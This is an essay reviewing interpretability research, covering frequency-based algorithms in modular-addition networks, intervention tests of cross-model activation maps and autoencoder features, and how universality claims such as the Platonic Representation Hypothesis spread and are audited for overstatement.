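In trained networks with one to four layers, sine waves described the first-layer neurons well. In most settings, replacing these neurons with fitted waves did not reduce accuracy. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n. By the paper's theorem, 10 random frequencies for n = 59, or 21 for n = 5,900, are enough to give at least a 50% chance that every wrong answer scores below the correct one by at least half the maximum score.

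A more abstract claim covers more networks but rules out less. At the extreme, "the network computes the correct sum" is true of every accurate network, so it gives no information about mechanism. A claim is informative if it could be false of an accurate network. The claim about sine waves, for example, would be false of a network that memorised the whole addition table.

| Description | Where it holds |
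|---|---|
| The network gives correct sums | Every accurate network, by definition |
| A few frequencies together single out the answer | Most networks that McCracken and colleagues tested, but not those with a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings, which use nearly all frequencies |
| Pairs of numbers form a disc in the first layer | The "clock" and "pizza" networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined, but not networks that keep the two vectors separate |
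| Scores follow the clock or the pizza formula | Depends on attention and width |
| Networks use the same matrix representations | Varies between seeds |

The abstract algorithm therefore makes a substantive claim, since it predicts how many frequencies a network needs and has known exceptions. Its weakest part is the definition of an approximate coset, which sets no useful limit on size, so even the set of all n numbers qualifies. Most of what the algorithm claims is about the sine waves and the number of frequencies. Networks that place numbers along lines would be a useful further test. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will explain networks trained on any group, but they did not test groups between the cyclic groups of modular addition and the permutation groups.

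The choice of level also matters when summarising these results. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the learned algorithm as trigonometric identities for modular addition. This fairly describes the algorithm's components, but researchers still dispute the order of its steps.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks trained on the complete table of a finite group. It proves that, with probability one, each neuron settles on a single irreducible representation, meaning one that cannot be split into smaller ones. In modular addition, this is a single frequency. For groups in which order does not matter, each neuron settles on whichever nontrivial representation is strongest at the start, and all are equally likely. The theory predicts that networks trained from different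 seeds will use the same family of representations but vary in which members they learn. The proof only covers neurons that square their summed inputs and an idealised form of training. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that, for groups in general, researchers can still identify which representations a network uses only after training.

### Intervention tests in larger models

Researchers cannot test a large language model on every input, so they often rely on scores that describe its activations. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) checks such scores against interventions, in which researchers change something inside a model and measure the effect on its output.

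One experiment fitted linear maps from one Pythia language model's activations to another's, for four pairs of models and layers. A descriptive test accepted a map if it explained more than half the variance in the second model's activations on new text, or if the models' CKA exceeded 0.5. The study also made five false versions of each map, for example by rotating it at random or shuffling how the activations were paired. The test accepted 12 of these 20 false maps. CKA compares the two sets of activations without using the map, so rotating the map cannot change the score. Another kind of false map, fitted on disjoint text, also passed the explained-variance criterion, explaining a median of 0.65 of the variance.

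The intervention test changed the first model's activations at one position in a text, used the map to make the corresponding change in the second model, and compared the effects on the two models' outputs. The median correlation between these effects was 0.80 for the 4 genuine maps and about zero for the 20 false ones. The test rejected all the false maps and kept all the genuine ones.

The study defines three rates for judging a test:

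| Rate | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Null acceptance | Share of known false candidates that the test accepts | 12 of 20 for the descriptive test, 0 of 20 with interventions |
| Positive acceptance | Share of known genuine candidates that it accepts | 4 of 4 for both |
| Consequence agreement | Share of accepted candidates, leaving out known false ones, that a separate test of their consequences supports | 45% for the autoencoder features below |

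The four maps labelled "genuine" are the ones fitted to correctly paired activations, so that label is partly an assumption. A similar experiment on protein models had firmer positive controls, including maps from a model to itself, and all six controls passed the combined tests. The Pythia models all come from one family and process text in the same units, so the experiment on them does not show that functional correspondences exist between unrelated models.

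A low null acceptance rate is not enough either. In another experiment, the study trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and matched each feature to the next token most over-represented when the feature was active. The descriptive test, which required that token to be more than four times as common as usual, rejected all 16 false features, for a null acceptance rate of zero.

The study then ablated (removed) each of 405 highly enriched features from the model's activations and checked whether this worsened predictions of the matching token more than other predictions. Of these features, 45% passed this test, compared with 0.5% of control features that were about as active but matched other tokens. Enrichment is therefore evidence about what a feature does, although more than half of the enriched features failed the test.

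Some of those failures may come from the test itself. In the smaller Pythia model, ablation detected 90% of directions chosen for their known effect on a token and supported 40% of the enriched features. In the larger model, the same check often gave effects opposite to those expected, so it could not measure the test's sensitivity. Activating features where they were normally silent supported 65% of them, and at least one of the two interventions supported 70%.

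## How universality claims spread in interpretability research

Researchers may keep repeating a universality claim unchanged after a test has weakened it. In *Epistemic clashes in network science*, Jacomy (2020) studied why the dispute over scale-free networks kept returning. He selected 40 documents from 1999 to 2019, including journal articles, preprints, blog posts and a set of lecture slides, and coded them for 12 recurring arguments.

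The dispute began in 2005, when Barabási published a paper on heavy tails in the timing of human activities such as sending email. Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral replied in a preprint that the power laws came from a faulty analysis and that a log-normal distribution fitted better. Bloggers joined within days. Barabási's team answered that fitting a log-normal without proposing a mechanism was "a mere exercise in statistics". Most participants then settled on the compromise that a heavy tail matters more than its exact form, and many thought the argument was over. Broido and Clauset surprised them by reopening it in 2018 with a preprint that drew its first reactions on Twitter.

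Participants usually blamed the dispute on a divide between physicists and statisticians. Jacomy finds this unconvincing, because Clauset had worked with both groups and helped to build the compromise. Jacomy thinks the two sides wanted different kinds of knowledge. Barabási looked for general laws, and assumed they existed so that he could decide which experiments to run. Clauset wanted accurate descriptions of particular networks, whether or not a law emerged.

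The word "universality" hid this difference because it could mean a specific law backed by a theory, some law that nobody had yet identified, or merely a pattern that turns up in many places. As evidence against the first kind of claim accumulated, defenders switched to the weaker meanings but kept the word. Six of the 40 documents argued for universality (four of them co-signed by Barabási), nine argued against it, and only one did both.

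Jacomy chose the documents behind these counts himself, and his explanation is an interpretation. It fits Clauset imperfectly, since testing nearly 1,000 networks is also an attempt to learn something general. But interpretability has a similar ambiguity. Trott calls the field "arguably nomothetic", meaning that it seeks general laws, although its researchers can only study particular models. A paper about a circuit in GPT-2 may therefore describe one network or treat it as a sample of all language models, and readers cannot always tell which.

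### Citations of the Platonic hypothesis

Koepke and colleagues name five papers that cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis without its experimental conditions, such as the small set of 1,024 image–caption pairs. They say researchers usually cite the hypothesis in its "broad, appealing form". The five examples show that some papers do this, but they don't establish how often it happens.

A few papers from June to November 2026 give some indication of whether the later corrections reached other researchers, though they are not a systematic survey. Papers that examine the hypothesis itself tend to discuss the corrections. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) and Shi and colleagues cover the corrections by Gröger and colleagues and by Koepke and colleagues. *The Concept of Representation in ML* and You and colleagues discuss the one by Gröger and colleagues.

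Papers that use the hypothesis for another purpose vary more:

- *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) defines it as "a universal statement" that any method of learning representations will converge on the same one. This is stronger than the original, which concerned increasingly capable models.
- *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) introduces it in its broad form and adopts the neighbour score as a primary measure.
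- *The Platonic Brain* (2026) mentions the Aristotelian hypothesis, but describes it as the claim that width and depth inflate similarity scores. That is the measurement problem that led to the hypothesis, which is about shared neighbours.
- *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) says it is unclear how far the Platonic hypothesis holds.

Brief citations can also leave out the limits of other universality claims. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) lists the study of shared weight subspaces by Kaushik and colleagues as an extension of this research. The mention is only a few words long and omits the fact that most of the models in that study descend from a few common ancestors.

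Citations are an imperfect guide to rigour. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) introduce the hypothesis in its broad form, but they compare language models using a version of CKA that corrects for chance. The average score in late layers was 0.78, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words.

### Do claims exceed their evidence?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured overstatement more systematically. They used the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which sorts questions by the evidence they require. Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests:

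| Rung | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Association | Do certain activations predict whether the model refuses? |
| 2. Intervention | Does changing those activations change how often it refuses? |
| 3. Counterfactual | For one prompt that the model answered, would different activations have made it refuse? |

Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. For example, a similarity score between two networks is on the first rung, so it cannot establish that they compute their answers in the same way.

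The language model Claude Opus 4.5, under human oversight, extracted 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. It gave each claim one rung for the method and another for the wording. For example, a probe is on rung 1, and the word "encodes" is on rung 3 under the coding rules, so a paper that used a probe to conclude that a model "encodes" a concept exceeded its evidence by two rungs.

Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% exceeded their evidence, 41.1% by one rung and 12.4% by two. Joshi and colleagues then reclassified 12 claims that exceeded their evidence only because of conventional wording, such as "the circuit" for a circuit that may not be the only one. This lowered the overstated share to 47.0%.

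The percentage also depends heavily on the rater. When seven language models rated the same claims with identical instructions, their figures ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. The figure from Claude Opus 4.5, one of the seven, fell to 41.9% under these conditions. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The models reached 0.66 for the methods but 0.56 for the wording, below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. These scores may overstate the reliability of the ratings, because the models learned from overlapping text and could share the same mistakes.

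The gap between claims and evidence depends heavily on how one reads a few verbs. The coding rules treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but a checklist in the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. If "encodes" claims only an association, a probe is sufficient evidence and the gap disappears. The rules also score "may encode" the same as "encodes".

The audit is reasonable evidence that interpretability papers often use wording that readers could take too strongly, though the exact share is uncertain. It is not evidence that the findings are wrong, and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it that way. One paper in their sample claims to have fully worked out an algorithm. On their scale that claim exceeds the paper's evidence, but several groups have replicated its results. The ladder also does not measure scope. A claim about one network can be on the same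 rung as a claim about all networks, so the audit does not show how common unsupported universality claims are.

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten papers for stated assumptions. Researchers often copy activations from one run of a model into another to find out which components matter. To conclude that a component normally causes a behaviour, they have to assume, among other things, that the copying does not switch on circuits that are usually dormant. None of the ten papers had a section listing such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a good score on a measure such as faithfulness as enough to support a causal claim.

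Lin and Liu selected these ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts are not estimates for the field. The missing sections are also weak evidence of a problem, because a separate section for assumptions is a convention borrowed from econometrics. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again recorded no such sections, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which don't show what the main texts contain. Their agreement on whether papers disclosed assumptions was low, at 0.26 on a similar scale.

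### What might help a broad claim to spread

Of the explanations for how universality claims spread, the use of default tools has the most direct evidence. Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues both reused the original 1,024 image–caption pairs, so a peculiarity of that data set could affect all three studies. Murphy and Brostow followed Huh and colleagues in cutting off unusually large activations in one comparison. That alone raised the average CKA between language models from 0.76 to 0.88. A default setting can therefore make networks look more alike in every study that adopts it.

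**Preprints and forum posts.** Jacomy found that self-published commentary followed within weeks of a contested paper, while refutations in journals took years. This suggests that informal channels are fast, but it doesn't show that they favour broad claims. Both rounds of the scale-free dispute began with preprints that criticised such claims. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that criticism in interpretability is hard to find because it is scattered across forums, Discord servers and Twitter threads. They give examples but do not measure how much criticism gets lost.

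**Few negative results are published.** Lan and colleagues also point out that failed attempts and small replications often do not fit the format of a paper. If 20 teams tested for a structure that does not exist, using a significance threshold of 0.05, one on average would get a false positive, and readers might see only that result. But nobody can calculate the size of this effect in interpretability without knowing how many negative results stay unpublished.

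A memorable name may help a universality claim spread. The historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller, whom Jacomy discusses, attributed part of the success of scale-free networks to "remarkably effective uses of language". The Platonic Representation Hypothesis also has a memorable name, and even its critics use Plato's name in their titles. Testing whether the name helped the hypothesis spread would require comparing it with similar claims that have plainer names.

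Striking plots, such as straight lines on logarithmic axes or months arranged in a circle, have led researchers to misread their data. These cases are evidence that plots can produce mistaken claims, but not that plots help those claims spread.

If all capable models shared one set of concepts that people could recognise, a method for inspecting one model might work on the others. Safety researchers therefore have a reason to want universality to be true, but this does not show that it has affected their judgement. Other groups have their own reasons. Koepke and colleagues report that people who favour training on language alone have taken the Platonic hypothesis as support for their approach, since it implies that the choice between text and images does not matter.

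### The case for bold conjectures

A claim can be useful before there is good evidence for it. In a blog post about his study, Jacomy defends the search for general laws by arguing that "to postulate is not to believe". Researchers can assume that a law exists, design experiments around it and learn from the failures. Experimenters used the scale-free model to decide what to look for, and their results eventually counted against its universality.

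The Platonic hypothesis prompted much better tests within two years. Gröger and colleagues corrected the similarity scores for chance, Koepke and colleagues used data sets with millions of items, and others then examined which kind of similarity remained. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) replaced the general claim with a theorem about one family of training methods. It proves that separately trained models learn the same representation, up to a rotation, under stated conditions, including that the two kinds of data depict the same world.

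Murphy and Brostow moved from comparing networks to intervening in them. For each word, they computed the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They used 1,446 words to fit a rotation between a text-only language model and a model that also processes images. When they rotated the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" directions into the second model and added the result to that model's activations for a photograph of a dog, the model answered "elephant". They had not used either word to fit the rotation. The second model was trained on paired images and text, which could explain the match, but similar transfers also worked with image classifiers that had never processed text.

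This defence is convincing only if the conjecture can be proved wrong. Watts complained that the scale-free claim slowly changed to fit all the evidence, and Clauset said it sounded unfalsifiable. The Platonic hypothesis was easier to test because it predicted that stronger language models would resemble vision models more closely. Koepke and colleagues tested this prediction on newer models and found that the trend levelled off on several benchmarks. They also thanked Phillip Isola, who co-proposed the hypothesis, for engaging openly with their disagreements.

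A conjecture can still do harm if others build on it before it is tested. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* cites six papers in which the hypothesis motivated methods for connecting vision and language models. The risk here is limited because such methods can work without full convergence and researchers can test their performance directly. An argument that images are unnecessary for training would depend much more on the broad claim.

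### Proposed remedies

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could keep reviewing papers after publication. It would collect criticism, replications and negative results, and record which experiments and earlier claims each conclusion depends on. Their motivating example is the disagreement over networks trained on group multiplication, where readers had to wait for a third paper to reconcile two peer-reviewed explanations.

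Such a record could alert someone citing the Platonic hypothesis to its revisions. However, the platform is still a proposal, and it would work only if enough researchers kept it up to date. Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can give a false impression of rigour.

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) gave automated checking a first trial with MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that reads a study, reruns its code and tests whether the findings extend to new models or data. They tried it on 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 produced by AI agents and ten written by people. The system agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of judgements. It caught 67 of the 87 failures the reviewers found, along with 51 they had missed. Versions that could not run the code agreed with the reviewers only about 45% of the time.

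In one study, the system obtained a correlation of 0.72, while the original report gave 0.66. Bai and colleagues traced the difference to the original analysis, which had used only some of the examples. More than 90% of the 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility check. This rate can't be applied to published papers, because most of the projects came from AI agents and a failure in any one of three runs counted. The comparison with human reviewers is also limited, because all three co-wrote the paper and each project had only one reviewer.

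Rerunning code catches errors in execution, but it can also reproduce a flawed measurement. For example, the original CKA scores for wide networks would be just as high on a second run. The system's tests on new models and data are more relevant to universality, but they would also need a suitable null model.

The easiest remedy is to state the scope of each claim. In their checklist, Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state what they measured, which rung their method reaches, which alternatives remain and where the result applies. One scope they give as an example is "GPT-2 small, English subject-verb agreement". Lin and Liu would also require authors to test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed.

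Scope statements help only if later papers repeat them. Huh and colleagues left open how to interpret their low scores for vision and language models, but readers who see only the broad form of the Platonic representation hypothesis will not learn this.
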